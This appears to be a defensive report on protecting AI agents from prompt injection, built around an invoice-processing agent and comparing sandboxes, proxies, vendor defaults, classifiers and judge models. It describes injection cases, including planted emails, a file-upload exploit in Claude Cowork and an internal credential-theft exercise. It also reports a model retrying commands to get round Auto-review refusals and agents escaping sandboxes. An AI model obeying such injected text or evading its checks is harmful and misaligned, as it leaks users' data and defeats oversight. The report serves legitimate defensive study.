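A request for an address that isn't on the list can wait up to two minutes for a person to approve it. This makes the list less of a nuisance, but someone has to be available. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that strict lists conflict with an agent's usefulness. An agent that does research on the web can't work from a short list, and each new service adds an entry to maintain. The invoice agent is an easier case because it needs very few addresses.

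Ghosh reports that all 13 of the system's end-to-end checks passed, including one that tried to reach the metadata address. These are the developer's own tests of an early version, so they show that the mechanisms work as designed but not how well they would withstand a determined attacker.

### Keys the script never holds

The text-recognition service identifies the company by a secret key. If the script held the key, the attacker's code could copy it and use it elsewhere, so Tracekit Box gives the script a meaningless placeholder. When the script sends a request to the service, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in one specified header, and only for the exact hosts that the operator has tied to the key. The proxy also blocks the placeholder or the key anywhere else in the traffic it can read, and removes the key from the service's replies.

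The proxy must add the key only to requests for particular hosts because, as McKerchar points out, the agent still writes the request, including the web address. If the proxy added the key to every request, a compromised agent could send one to the attacker's server, and the key would go with it.

McKerchar describes a stricter arrangement called a sealed tool. The agent picks a tool and fills in its parameters, and a separate process writes the request, adds the key and returns only the parsed reply. The agent can't choose the address or the headers. Somebody must define each tool in advance, so the agent can't improvise. McKerchar found no single project that fully implements this arrangement.

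Neither method stops an agent from misusing a service through the approved route. The attacker's code can't steal the text-recognition key, but it can still send the service thousands of pages at the company's expense.

When the script finishes, it prints a table of suppliers, amounts and account numbers, and the harness adds the table to the context. The sandbox has to let this output through, or the script would be useless. If the bank-account email was in the batch, the table includes the fraudster's account number.

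### What an attacker would have to break

Developers can build these restrictions in several ways, which differ mainly in what separates the attacker's code from the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs.

The lightest sandboxes use operating-system rules to restrict the script while it runs directly on the host's kernel. Examples are Seatbelt on macOS and, on Linux, Landlock and the namespace-based tool bubblewrap. To escape, an attacker needs either a gap in the rules or an exploitable bug in the kernel.

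An ordinary container, such as one made with Docker, has a packaged file system and usually combines namespaces, cgroups and a system-call filter. It still shares the host's kernel, so a single kernel bug may let an agent escape.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This is a program that receives the container's system calls and handles many of them itself. For the rest it makes its own calls to the host and never passes the originals straight through, as gVisor (2021) explains. The attacker generally has to compromise this program first, and then find a bug in the host's kernel that the program's own calls can reach.

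A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own complete kernel. An attacker who takes control of that guest kernel is still inside the sandbox. To get out, the attacker must also defeat either the processor-supported boundary around the virtual machine or the software that manages it. Less code in that software usually means fewer bugs to exploit. Firecracker, the manager that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built for its cloud, has about 50,000 lines, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, an older and more general manager.

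This gives a rough order of strength, though the ranking of the lighter sandboxes is somewhat uncertain. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but doesn't rank Seatbelt, because the comparison depends on the type of attack. Wang and Zheng, who built a sandbox on operating-system rules, recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

### What each construction costs

Published timings come from different tests, mostly run by people with a product to promote. Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command on a workstation under Sandlock and under Docker. *Nanvix* (2026), which introduces a competing kind of virtual machine, timed a small web server from the first request to the first reply, starting with no server running, so its times shouldn't be compared with Wang and Zheng's.

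| Construction | What the attacker must defeat | Start-up time | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock with a system-call filter | The rules or the host's kernel | About 6 ms in all, 5 ms of it added by Sandlock (Wang and Zheng) | No measurable loss in a database test; about 35 millionths of a second added per network round trip when the tool checks each message |
| Seatbelt | The rules or the macOS kernel | No measured figure | No measured figure |
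| bubblewrap | The rules or the host's kernel | About 30 ms, listed without a described test (Wang and Zheng) | No measured figure |
| Docker container | The container's settings or the host's kernel | About 44 times as long as Sandlock, or roughly 260 ms (Wang and Zheng) | About 76% of normal speed in the same database test |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the host's | 161 ms (*Nanvix*) | Slower file and network use; little effect on computation |
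| Firecracker, fresh start | The virtual machine's manager or its hardware boundary | 1,055 ms (*Nanvix*) | About 3 MB of extra memory per machine; slower disk and network |
| Firecracker, from a saved snapshot | Same | 69 ms (*Nanvix*) | Same |

For comparison, an ordinary process with no sandbox took 3 ms to start in the *Nanvix* test. The figures from that test are medians, and gVisor's start times varied widely, with the slowest 1% taking about 1.2 seconds or more.

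Agache and colleagues at AWS report that Firecracker boots in less than 125 ms, about an eighth of the *Nanvix* figure. The results are compatible because they measure different things. The AWS team measured the time until the guest kernel launched its first process, using a virtual machine with no network connection. The *Nanvix* figure includes setting up the network, starting the web server and answering a request. The choice of guest kernel can matter even more. In the AWS tests, the standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel added 900 ms.

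How much gVisor slows a program depends on how often the program makes system calls. In 2021 the project reported that intercepting a call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for an ordinary call. That figure may be out of date, since *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) announced an interception method faster than one of the project's older ones. Computation hardly slows down, because the code runs directly on the processor, as gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains. gVisor's *Production guide* warns of slower performance for databases and other programs that read and write heavily.

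These delays are small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40%. The model took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond. The invoice agent's user probably wouldn't notice the delay.

Start-up time matters more if the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. Wang and Zheng note that a coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and a quarter of a second on each adds up. A harness can avoid most of this delay by keeping one sandbox for the whole job, as Tracekit Box does, or by keeping some ready in advance, as AWS does. At 125 ms per start, AWS needs one spare virtual machine for every eight it creates per second.

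Strong isolation also hides the agent from a company's security software. McKerchar recommends running endpoint detection, which watches a computer for suspicious processes and file changes, on every machine that hosts an agent. But *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine used for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but these are less useful than live monitoring during an attack.

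For most companies, the type of sandbox probably matters less than how well they configure it. Anthropic found gVisor, the system-call filter and the virtual-machine software dependable, but a network proxy it had written itself failed. This is one company's account, however, and McKerchar cites a recent case, Copy.Fail, as a reminder that isolation on a shared kernel has limits. Developers disclosed that in 2026 agents reached outside systems from test environments, in some cases because isolation was misconfigured.

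### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, has published one of the more specific sets of rules for configuring a sandbox. Its *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* is mainly about coding agents on developers' machines, but most of it applies to any agent that runs code.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the rules because a harness can check only the command it launches. If the harness permits Python but forbids a particular download program, an attacker can have Python start that program, and the harness has no control over the second process. Operating system rules cover the second process too. Anthropic says the file restrictions in Claude Code's sandbox apply to every program that a command starts.

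The first mandatory control blocks network access except to known-good locations. An open connection lets an attacker operate the machine remotely or copy secrets from it. NVIDIA recommends a narrow list of permitted addresses, approval for anything else, and a company-wide list of forbidden addresses that users can't override. It also advises restricting name lookups to trusted servers, which blocks the route in step 1 of the connection above.

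The second is to block writes outside the workspace. Some files elsewhere on a computer run automatically, such as a command shell's settings file, which runs whenever the user opens a new terminal. If an attacker can add a line to that file, the line will later run outside the sandbox, so the attacker doesn't need to break out of it. NVIDIA would forbid changes to such files even if the user approves them, but would let the user approve other writes outside the workspace.

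The third is to block writes to the agent's configuration files, including those inside the workspace. These files can define hooks, which are commands that run when a certain event occurs, or the commands that start a local MCP server. These commands often run outside the sandbox. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md aren't programs, but the agent reads them at the start of later sessions, so a hostile sentence in one can keep influencing it. NVIDIA doesn't allow the user to approve these writes through a prompt, so the user has to edit the files by hand.

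This control prevents the agent from planting a hostile configuration, but doesn't help when one comes from elsewhere. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, an attacker put a hook in a shared code repository, and Claude Code ran the hook when it opened the downloaded folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait to read such settings until the user had accepted the trust prompt.

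NVIDIA recommends six further controls. Together they make the machine harder to explore and limit the damage from hooks, local MCP settings and kernel exploits:

- Block reads outside the workspace, so that a compromised agent can't search the rest of the disk for secrets.
- Sandbox the whole development environment, including hooks, skills and MCP start-up scripts, and run it under a separate user account where possible. A sandbox around the agent's commands alone leaves these other programs unconfined.
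- Give the sandbox its own kernel, so that an exploit against that kernel doesn't compromise the host's.
- Ask the user each time an action would break an isolation rule. With a standing approval, an injected command could use permission that the user gave for something else.
- Add secrets from outside the sandbox, as Tracekit Box does, so that the agent has none to reveal.
- Clean out or replace the sandbox regularly. Code and credentials left over from old jobs would otherwise be available to the next attacker.

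In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking either reads of the credentials folder or connections to the outside address would have stopped the theft.

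NVIDIA says its guidance doesn't address inaccurate or "adversarially manipulated output", which it treats as the user's responsibility. The guidance doesn't cover the bank-account email, so an agent could follow all nine recommendations and still put the fraudster's number on the payment list.

### Harm through permitted actions

The forwarding email also gets past most of these controls, because the agent is allowed to use the mail tool. McKerchar writes that sandboxing does not protect against misuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job. Ghosh describes the same limit in Tracekit Box, which controls whom the agent may contact, "not what it says".

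The fraudster's email makes the invoice agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. When the agent tries to forward the invoices, an ordinary access check correctly confirms that it may read them and use the mail tool, but doesn't determine whether the request came from the employee or from the fraudster's email.

A stronger sandbox doesn't solve this, because the agent needs its authority to do the job. The invoice agent reads untrusted text, has access to sensitive information and can act on the outside world. The "Rule of Two", a design rule that McKerchar cites, would not allow one agent to have all three powers.

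This happened with Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Its list of permitted addresses included Anthropic's own servers, which the agent needed to work. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions to read other files in the workspace and upload them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to a permitted address.

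Keeping the user's credentials outside the sandbox made no difference, because the attacker had supplied a different key. The attacker had no access to the user's files, but Claude did. Anthropic concluded that an entry on an address list is a "capability grant", because it permits everything an agent can do at that address, including functions the operator never considered. Anthropic then changed the proxy to pass only requests that carry the session's own token, which blocks uploads to a stranger's account.

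Other sandboxes let operators set rules more specific than an address. Sandlock can allow an agent to read from a website but not upload to it, or limit the agent to certain pages. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy must decrypt it to apply such rules. Otherwise, the proxy can read little more than the server's name. For decryption to work, the operator must first make programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's certificate. Even a precise rule can't control what a permitted service does next. Ghosh warns that some services fetch other addresses on a caller's behalf and could pass data on that way.

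The equivalent rule for the forwarding email is a list of permitted recipients, which works only if the mail tool or the harness enforces it on every message. Such a list would be less practical for an agent whose job is to answer new customers.

Dividing the work can reduce the agent's authority further. In Wang and Zheng's design, a developer can run a task in stages, each in its own sandbox, with a channel that carries data from one to the next. One stage could read the supplier emails but not send mail, and a second could send the payment list without access to the mailbox. Even if the forwarding email misled the first stage, that stage could not forward anything.

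Wang and Zheng acknowledge that their tool limits what each stage can do but not what passes between them, so a compromised first stage could still influence the second through its output. The bank-account email works even if the first stage isn't compromised. The first stage reads the invoice correctly and passes on the fraudster's account number, which the second stage needs to write the list.

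## Why sandboxing became the usual first defence

Despite these gaps, agent developers ship and recommend sandboxes more often than any other defence. Users run agents in a sandbox less often than this suggests, because on a user's own machine someone often has to switch it on.

### Which products switch it on

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents that can run on the user's own machine. Three other products run on the vendor's machines: GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which proposes changes to a code repository; OpenAI's Codex cloud; and Claude Managed Agents, a service on which Anthropic's customers run their own agents.

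The settings in the table come from the vendors' documentation, which is reliable about defaults but doesn't show what users choose. The sources are Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for both forms of Codex, Cursor's *Run Modes*, Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* and *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, GitHub's documentation, and Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* and *Cloud sandbox reference* for Managed Agents.

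| Product and date of the settings | Type of isolation | On by default? | Default network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | Operating-system rules around shell commands (Seatbelt or bubblewrap) | No | No sandbox limit; once the sandbox is on, a prompt for each new domain |
| Codex on the user's machine, June 2026 | Operating-system rules (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap with a system-call filter on Linux) | Yes | None |
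| Cursor, November 2026 | Operating-system rules around shell commands (Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock or bubblewrap on Linux) | Yes, in the recommended mode since May 29, 2026 | A built-in list of package managers and developer sites, plus the user's own list |
| Gemini CLI, August 2026 | A choice of Docker or Podman container, Seatbelt, gVisor and others | No, unless the user turns off approvals | No sandbox limit; the default Seatbelt profile also allows network access |
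| Copilot cloud agent, August 2026 | A GitHub Actions environment with a firewall | Yes | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list, mostly of package sources |
| Codex cloud, June 2026 | A container that OpenAI manages | Yes | Open during setup, then none while the agent works |
| Claude Managed Agents, November 2026 | A fresh Linux container for each session | Yes | Almost unrestricted if the customer creates the environment through the API; limited if through Claude Studio |

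McKerchar writes in the Sophos article that most harnesses now come with some kind of sandbox, but that "for most, it is off by default". This is about right for agents on the user's own machine. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenClaw all leave the sandbox off until the user enables it. So does GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, whose sandbox is still in public preview, according to GitHub. The GitHub Copilot app also normally starts with local sandboxing off, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*. Codex and Cursor are the exceptions.

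The statement doesn't fit the three hosted services, which all isolate the agent by default. Hosting companies have their own reason to do this, because they must protect their machines and other customers from whatever an agent runs. McKerchar advises companies to prefer hosted environments where they can, because these isolate the agent more strongly and need less configuration.

Most of the local products restrict commands without a container, so it would be inaccurate to call "containerisation" the standard for agents. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor run commands directly on the user's machine and restrict them with operating-system rules. Gemini CLI can use a container, and the two hosted services from OpenAI and Anthropic do.

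Network defaults vary much more than isolation does. A customer who sets up Claude Managed Agents through the API gets a properly isolated container that can contact any site outside a general blocklist, and its shell commands run without approval. That container protects Anthropic's machines well, but an injected instruction could still make the agent send out everything the customer has put inside. Claude Code's cloud sessions, by contrast, start with a list of permitted domains, according to Anthropic. Even such a list can be broad, as Cursor's built-in one includes github.com and every address under googleapis.com, where an attacker could have an account as easily as the user.

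An enabled sandbox may also fail to start. For example, the default security policy in Ubuntu 24.04 and later blocks a feature that bubblewrap needs. When the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or an administrator has changed the `failIfUnavailable` setting. On Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox unless the user runs it inside the Linux subsystem.

The Gemini CLI row no longer describes what Google offers most individuals. Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and consumer subscribers on June 18, 2026. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reported that organisations with enterprise licences and users with paid API keys kept access.

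### Approval fatigue

The older safeguard is to ask the user before each action. Claude Code is read-only by default and asks before it changes a file or runs most commands, though not harmless ones such as `echo`, which only prints text. NVIDIA describes manual approval as the most common way to manage the risk of indirect injection.

An approval prompt protects the user only if the user reads it and can judge whether to approve the request. Suppose the invoice agent asks the employee to approve every command. After thirty harmless requests to open files and convert PDFs, the employee will probably approve the thirty-first at a glance. Because nearly every request is legitimate, approving without reading rarely causes harm, and the employee learns to keep doing it. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue", and NVIDIA calls it habituation.

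Paying attention doesn't fully solve the problem, because the prompt may not show whether an action is safe. A request to run the script that reads amounts off the invoices looks the same whether or not one of the PDFs contains an exploit that will take over the script. To tell the difference, the employee would have to inspect the PDFs and the library that opens them, which is more work than adding up the invoices by hand.

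With a sandbox, the harness can skip many of these permission prompts because the operating system limits what the command can do. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal usage.

Anthropic didn't say how many users the figure covers, over what period or for what kind of work, or whether it compared the same tasks with and without the sandbox. Its own engineers may not be typical, and a sandbox that permits more domains will produce fewer prompts. Claude Code has one mode that approves most sandboxed commands automatically and another that keeps the usual prompts, and Anthropic says the sandbox enforces the same restrictions in both. The reduction in prompts therefore comes from the automatic approvals, which the sandbox makes reasonable.

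The figure is good evidence that a sandbox can remove most interruptions, but not that it makes users safer. Anthropic wrote that sandboxing "safely" reduces prompts but did not publish a count of attacks stopped. It also didn't report whether people read the remaining 16 prompts more carefully, which would be the main benefit to hope for.

Other vendors also use sandboxing in place of approval prompts. Gemini CLI turns its sandbox on by default when a user chooses "yolo" mode, which approves every tool call. Cursor stopped offering its "Ask Every Time" mode to new users on May 22, 2026, a week before it released the current recommended mode. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled* describes the sandbox as a replacement for approving commands one by one.

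Replacing approval prompts with a sandbox works poorly for actions that the sandbox doesn't cover. In the case of the forwarding email, a prompt before each outgoing message would show the employee the strange address. OpenAI therefore keeps some prompts. Codex always prompts the user before it uses an outside tool that labels the action as destructive, though this depends on the tool's developer applying the label.

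McKerchar suggests approving safe and frequent actions automatically and saving people's attention for rare, irreversible ones. Each approval by a person should also apply to only one request, for instance through a one-time code or a passkey, so that an agent can't reuse it. The invoice agent might then ask for approval only once each morning, before it sends the payment list.

Some vendors have instead handed part of the decision to a model. In Cursor's recommended mode, a command that fails inside the sandbox can run again outside it if a classifier allows it. Codex offers a similar reviewer as an option for actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Fatigue doesn't affect these reviewers, but their decisions about which commands may leave the deterministic sandbox are probabilistic. Cursor warns that its classifier can allow a call the user would have blocked.

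### Why developers chose it

Vendors had a commercial reason to build sandboxes, which was to reduce interruptions, and also a technical one. They were building coding agents, which NVIDIA points out run arbitrary code by design, because an agent has to run the program it writes to see whether it works. Developers can't solve this by banning unfamiliar code, because the agent's job is to write new code. Other agents, such as the invoice agent, increasingly write throwaway scripts too. Coding agents were early and popular, so their defences probably became the model for other agents, but this is an inference from the order of events.

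There is stronger evidence that developers could reuse existing tools. Seatbelt and bubblewrap are older than these agents, and Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use one or both. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes an experimental feature that uses both. Cloud companies had also spent years learning to run strangers' code safely, which is why gVisor and Firecracker were available. GitHub runs its cloud agent in GitHub Actions, its existing service for automated builds and tests. Customers of Claude Managed Agents can use sandboxes from the cloud providers Cloudflare, Daytona and Modal, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Modal's sandboxes are built on the same foundation as the rest of its computing service.

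A sandbox also works regardless of how the model behaves. *Sandboxing*, the documentation for an agent in the Zed code editor, explains that the operating system blocks a forbidden action whether or not the agent follows its instructions. Anthropic similarly advises customers of Managed Agents that "Model behavior is not a security control". The sandbox's restrictions stay the same when the model changes, which is valuable to a vendor that replaces its model every few months.

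This independence has limits in practice. When Cursor introduced its sandbox in version 2.0, some models did not support it, so Cursor used a list of approved commands for them instead (Cursor, *Agent Sandboxing*). The model can also affect whether a command stays in the sandbox. If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the second attempt runs without a prompt. Anthropic provides a strict setting that disables these retries, and a company that relies on the sandbox should turn it on.

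Sandbox rules are also easy to test. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Code include a test in which the user asks the agent to create a file in their home directory. If the file appears and nobody has permitted writing there, the sandbox is not working properly. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program under the Codex sandbox and, on macOS, can log what the sandbox blocked. When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, a warning on the proposed code change shows the address and the command that tried to reach it.

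Administrators can also enforce the rules centrally. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that an organisation's administrators could set the firewall for all their repositories at once and stop individual repositories from adding addresses. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company requires its own staff to use Codex in a sandbox, with approval needed before the agent contacts an unfamiliar domain. An auditor who already checks firewalls and file permissions against a catalogue such as SP 800-53 can collect the same kind of evidence about a sandbox. This probably helped large companies to approve agents, but it seems less likely to have driven the first products, since Anthropic's announcement emphasised autonomy and fewer prompts.

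Finally, one company can install a sandbox without asking anyone else to change. Anthropic published the software behind Claude Code's sandbox as an open-source preview, and that software can also confine other vendors' agents and MCP servers. The suppliers who email the invoice agent don't need to know the sandbox exists, but if the company wanted signed invoices, every supplier would have to start signing them.

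### Ready-made sandboxes

Companies have since turned the sandbox into a separate product that users can put around an agent from almost any vendor. Docker sells one called Docker Sandboxes, in which each sandbox is a microVM rather than an ordinary container. Docker lists Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Cursor and GitHub Copilot among the supported agents, and users can start any of them with a single command.

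Docker skips the agents' approval prompts by default, on the grounds that "The sandbox is the safety, not the prompt", so the network rules matter a great deal. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a sandbox that blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them. According to Docker's *Policies*, the "Balanced" policy initially allows connections to AI providers, package managers, code hosts and common cloud services, a list about as generous as Cursor's.

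Docker also advertises that the user's machine "stays untouched", which overstates the protection. By default, the agent works directly on the user's project folder, and its changes appear on the machine immediately. The agent could delete work the user hasn't saved elsewhere, or plant a hook that later runs outside the sandbox. The microVM protects the rest of the computer from the agent, but the user still has to review the agent's changes to the project.

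The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project is for companies that run many agents on their own servers. Kubernetes is open-source software for running containers across many machines, and the project adds a standard way to request an isolated, long-running environment for a single agent. Operators can use gVisor or another stronger form of isolation for these environments.

Products like these make sandboxing very cheap. A standard Copilot subscription includes local sandboxing, and GitHub charges $0.000024 per compute second for its cloud version, or about nine cents an hour, plus small charges for memory and storage.

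### Ease or fit

Several of these causes concern convenience. Developers had the tools, could install them on their own, and could sell the result as a way to reduce interruptions. One could therefore fairly object that sandboxing became the usual first defence because it was easy to deploy, and that how well it suited the threat mattered little.

The placement of the sandboxes supports this objection. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but its file tools, web tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. GitHub acknowledges that its firewall doesn't apply to MCP servers either, and that a sophisticated attack may get past it. Yet web tools and MCP servers are two of the main ways for a stranger's text to reach an agent. Some early marketing claims were also too strong. In October 2025 Anthropic claimed that sandboxing leaves even a successful injection "fully isolated", but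 the later upload of a user's files from Claude Cowork went through an address the sandbox permitted.

McKerchar compares this choice to one that security teams faced about a decade ago, when they stopped trying to prevent all malware from running, assumed that some would get in, and concentrated on limiting how far it could spread. McKerchar recommends the same approach to agents because determined attackers can still get past the filters meant to stop injections. Designs that put a strict policy engine between the model and its actions look promising, but none of the mainstream harnesses that McKerchar examined had adopted them. Limiting the damage is therefore worthwhile even if it prevents few attacks.

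This answer justifies having a sandbox, but not relying on one alone. McKerchar calls sandboxes' guarantee "weak" and notes that agents have escaped from them, sometimes only because they couldn't finish a task inside. In McKerchar's article, sandboxing is one of seven measures, alongside controls on credentials, network traffic and approvals.

The objection matters more for some agents than others. The worst things a hijacked coding agent can do, such as stealing keys or installing malware, mostly involve running code, so a sandbox is a good defence even if developers chose it partly for convenience. The invoice agent's most likely expensive mistake is paying the fraudster, so a company that has already confined the agent's scripts would gain little from buying a stronger sandbox.

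## How content checks work and how often they fail

A sandbox doesn't stop either of the two fraudulent emails, so protection has to come from checks on what the agent reads and does. A harness can run a check before text enters the context, when the model requests a tool call, or before a message is sent. Developers can also train the model to give less weight to instructions from strangers.

### Fixed rules for formats and values

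A format validator compares structured data with a schema, which lists the required fields and what each may contain. For the payment list, a schema might require a supplier name of no more than 80 characters, a positive amount, and an account number with valid check digits. The validator accepts or rejects each row, and the harness can send a rejected row back to the model for correction.

This works well against accidental errors. If the text-recognition service misreads one digit of an account number, the check digits will usually reveal it. But this doesn't stop either of the fraudulent emails, because both are well formed.

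A schema is more useful between two parts of a system. For example, one model might read the emails and fill in the rows, while a second model, which sees only the rows, sends the list. A request in an email to forward invoices doesn't fit into an amount or an account number, so it can't reach the model that sends email. A free-text field, such as a payment note, would let it through.

An allowed-value check examines the arguments of a tool call. The harness compares the recipient with a list of approved addresses, or the account number with the company's supplier records. It then allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person. The recipient list stops the forwarding email however the fraudster words it. Comparing account numbers flags the bank-account email if the company already has that supplier on file.

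Allowed-value checks fail when the harmful value is one the company permits. If suppliers are on the recipient list and a fraudster has hijacked one supplier's mailbox, the agent can send other suppliers' invoices there. The checks can also fail if the agent is able to edit the records they rely on, because a fraudster could then send one email to change the account number on file and another to collect the payment.

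### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting leaves every email in the context but shows the model where each one came from. In one version, the harness puts unusual delimiters around each tool result, and the developer instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. Microsoft uses spotlighting to isolate untrusted inputs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the employee's request after the tool result, so the last instruction in the context is genuine. Neither method returns a verdict or discards anything, and both add only a little text.

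The marks help only if the model acts on them, and an attacker can write text that seems to belong to the user's task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated prompt sandwiching by presenting the attacker's action as a step the agent had to take before finishing the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't help, because the injected text appears to support it. For example, an email might describe forwarding to the outside address as a routine step in processing invoices.

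Marking makes no difference to the bank-account email. The agent copies the account number because it already treats the number as data from the sender.

### Classifiers and rare attacks

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores one item at a time, and the harness discards any item whose score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also discards more harmless items.

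The classifier is likely to catch the forwarding email if the wording resembles its training examples, and likely to miss it if the request reads like ordinary office procedure. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks didn't look harmful out of context. A classifier couldn't flag them without also flagging far more legitimate text. The bank-account email contains no instruction for the classifier to detect.

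Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 documents, of which 10 are malicious, and the classifier catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The expected number of alarms is

$$10 \times 0.95 + 99{,}990 \times 0.01 = 9.5 + 999.9 \approx 1{,}009$$

Only 9.5 of those alarms, or 0.94%, are real. A person who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 34 hours to find nine or ten attacks. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 10,500. Raising the classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more attacks.

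If the harness discards flagged documents without anyone reviewing them, the company loses about 1,000 harmless documents, as well as the useful part of any document that contains an attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test of an agent protected by the classifier PromptGuard. Under one attack, the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks, because PromptGuard discards any email or document it flags, including the data the agent needs.

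### A second model as judge

A judge is a general-purpose language model that reads content or a proposed action and decides whether to allow it. Unlike most classifiers, it can also read the user's request. If the employee asked only for a payment list, a judge can detect that forwarding invoices was not part of the request. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses this idea in a detector that assesses how risky an action is and whether it fits the user's intent.

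In Codex, a judge called Auto-review checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. When it refuses one, Codex tells the working model not to try anything substantially similar. The model doesn't always comply, so the effectiveness of a refusal depends on how well the harness enforces it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from test tasks that started just after such a refusal. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured Auto-review. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts.

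Other checks observe how a model behaves when it is given untrusted text. DataSentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, instructions in the tool results probably caused it, because summarising them shouldn't require that call.

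All of these checks expose a model to the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to mislead the check as well as the agent. Nasr and colleagues found injections against MELON that took effect during the real task but stayed inactive during the summary. The bank-account email is even harder for a judge to catch, because the employee asked for a payment list and the agent is sending one, so the action fits the request.

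### Filters on replies and links

An output filter examines a message just before it leaves. It may look for secret keys, card numbers or confidential files, then pass the message, remove part of it or block it. A link filter does the same for web addresses. Links need special care because some chat programs load images as soon as they display a reply, and an image's address can contain stolen data. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without any action by the user.

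A link filter can allow only approved sites, or refuse addresses that no search engine has indexed. The second rule blocks addresses that an attacker has just built to contain a company's data, because they won't be in any index. But neither rule helps if the agent can send the data by email or through an approved site. A filter that looks for known patterns can also miss data that the agent has encoded or split up.

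For the forwarding email, an output filter could hold any message that sends invoices to an outside address. The filter would need to know which documents are confidential, and it would also hold legitimate messages if the agent returned incorrect invoices to suppliers. It would help little against the bank-account email, because a payment list is supposed to contain account numbers.

### Training the model to rank instructions

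Developers can also train a model to follow the instruction hierarchy, in which text from third parties has no authority of its own. The model practises on examples where instructions from different sources conflict, and the training rewards it for following the higher-ranked source. The trained model receives role labels and text as usual and is less likely to follow an instruction in a tool result, but it doesn't produce a separate verdict on the text.

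OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the automated attacker that the company uses for much of this training. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in a test based on GPT-Red, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It resisted 99.99% of attempts by a user to override higher-ranking instructions. These are large improvements, but the tests resemble the training, so the results may not hold against an attacker who uses different methods. GPT-6 Sol, released later, scored 97.13% on indirect injections, according to Cross.

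Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more robust. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack tools against the same small model, then retrained a separate copy on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 and the other 4,282. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, because a tool that finds a working trick tends to reword it thousands of times. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

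PIPETTE trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, and rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hardest tasks.

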